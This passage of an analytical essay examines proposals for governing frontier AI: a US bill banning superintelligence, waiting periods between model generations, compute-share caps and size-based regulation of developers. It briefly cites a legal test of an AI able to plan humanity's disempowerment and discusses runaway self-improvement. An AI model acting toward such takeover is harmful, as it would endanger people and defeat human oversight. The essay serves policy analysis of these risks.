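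Someone would also have to decide when monitoring was good enough to go beyond the limit. OpenAI accepts that interpreting common standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", but leaves open who would exercise it and what role governments would play. If OpenAI and its competitors decided, each would be judging whether its own next product could exceed the limit.

### A ban on AI that can "match or exceed" people

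The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026 sets no numerical limit. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page official summary, gives two tests for artificial superintelligence. A system meets the first if it shows abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if somebody could easily modify it to do so. It meets the second if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing the US government.

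The sponsors' press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes the first test differently, defining superintelligence as AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". A model might equal good professionals in mathematics, programming and translation but be unable to manage a project or teach a class. It would plausibly match people across a broad range of tasks without exceeding them in most domains. If matching people is enough, the bill might already prohibit some models in use, but if a model must exceed them, the bill would apply only to future ones. Neither wording specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

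The legality of many of the borderline projects discussed earlier would depend on the words "easily be modified". If a few days of fine-tuning would take a published model over the line, the model itself is illegal, and so is every copy already downloaded. Officials would have to judge how much extra training counts as easy, the question Pistillo and Villalobos tried to answer with 15%.

A new cabinet-level department, advised by a board of independent experts, would enforce the ban. It would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found. Development of advanced AI would pause until the department had working rules and a review process. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).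 Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, so the courts would probably make the final decision on the definition. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give fair warning.

The definition describes the risk people fear more closely than any count of operations does. But a laboratory cannot apply it before training, and nobody can safely test a finished system against it. The same is true of MIRI's definition. According to the press report, the bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats have since won the midterm elections and take over in January, but the president opposes sweeping federal oversight and could veto the bill. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, so treaty drafters could use its definition as a starting point. They would then have to decide who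 does the department's job internationally.

### Sixty days between models

In his outline of 30 November 2026, Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and aims instead to control how quickly each generation of models helps build the next. A wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to each significantly more capable model, and a regulator could lengthen it. Amodei compares the wait to the control rod of a nuclear reactor, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), a report in the Greek business press. There would probably be narrow exceptions for work on safety and security.

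If each model needs its predecessor's help, the wait caps the number of generations in a year. A 60-day wait allows about six, a 90-day wait about four, and Anthropic's own 14-day version 26. The rule would hardly affect a laboratory that needs eight months to develop each model but would bind one that had automated the process, so it becomes stricter as progress speeds up. This suits the danger of runaway self-improvement better than a FLOP limit does. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI help.

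Critics think the waits are far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude models would be enough once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks the United States would need an international agreement.

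Elapsed time is easy to measure, but the activity it governs is hard to define. For example, an engineer might ask the new model to fix a fault in software that prepares training data, or to summarise papers on training methods, and it is unclear whether either task would count. A laboratory could also advance in many small steps, with no model "significantly more capable" than the last, much as four companies could each stay below the EU's one-third rule. Other governments could not see any of this from outside, but evaluators inside the laboratory could, and Amodei wants them to have access like an employee's. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, reports that laboratories have so far given evaluators less access than that, partly to protect their intellectual property. An American company would presumably be even less open with a Chinese evaluator.

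Amodei's fifth principle ties limits to capability. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion article, summarises it as a preference for blocking individual models over capping compute. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires, and would stop the training or deployment of models without those safeguards, even if there were no imminent threat. thezvi complains that Anthropic prefers capability tests to perplexity but has not named a concrete measure. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how AI might develop, object to the whole approach in an essay quoted by Common Dreams. They argue that regulators don't know how to determine a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval could let companies continue dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

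In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a limit that requires no judgment about individual models. They would cap the share of each company's computing that goes to research on new capabilities at 15%. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing for this. Each company would disclose how it divides its computing, and an independent auditor would verify the figures. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year, which they regard as time to arrange something more durable.

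A cap on a share weakens as the total grows. Cutting research from 64% to 15% reduces it by a factor of about 4.3. If a company's computing grew 2.6 times a year, the rate that Epoch AI estimated for computing capacity, its research would be back to the old amount after 18 months:

ln(64 ÷ 15) ÷ ln(2.6) ≈ 1.5 years

Auditors would also have to classify the work. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is safety research, but a better method of teaching models to follow instructions could count as safety or capabilities research. Companies would have a strong reason to describe borderline projects as safety work or customer service, particularly since they can train new models on customers' conversations.

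A delay before public release is easier to monitor than any of these, because anyone can see when a product goes on sale. But ChinaTalk points out that a delay does not slow capability growth, since the laboratory can keep building while it waits. It would mostly deprive followers of new models to learn from.

### Regulating large developers

Another answer to the problems of measuring models is to regulate the companies that build them. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which suggests annual spending on AI research as one possible trigger. The duties would apply to all of a covered company's work, so it could not escape them by splitting a training run or relying on inference. Small companies and universities would be exempt whatever method they used.

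Anthropic's framework of June 2026 combines a compute threshold with a financial one. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Officials would review the criteria at least yearly, and the law would eventually replace the compute threshold with one based on capability. Covered companies would have to publish a risk report every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

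This is close to what Heim and Koessler proposed, with a second filter for size. The size test answers part of a complaint that Hot Air relays about sample legislation from Anthropic's lobbyists, which also sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The critic puts today's frontier models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher, and fears that the legislation would cover smaller companies. The revenue and spending tests would exempt those companies, so the low threshold would do little harm, and it leaves room for better algorithms. Hooker's objection still applies to models below the threshold, such as a strong student model from a large company that has never trained anything above 10^25 FLOP.

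Revenue and spending are the easiest of these measures to know in advance, and listed companies already publish audited accounts. They work less well between states, because a military laboratory has no revenue and its government can hide its budget or pay for its chips through another ministry. A billion dollars also buys more research where salaries are lower. A developer could split into several companies, each below the limits, unless the rules treat companies under common control as one, which the American chip rule of November 2026 does for linked data centres.

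A test based on company size also works much better for imposing duties than for imposing bans. Requiring every large developer to file a risk report is a small burden, even if most of those developers are harmless. But if a treaty banned training above a certain level only for rich companies, a small company could do the same dangerous work, and investors would soon fund one.
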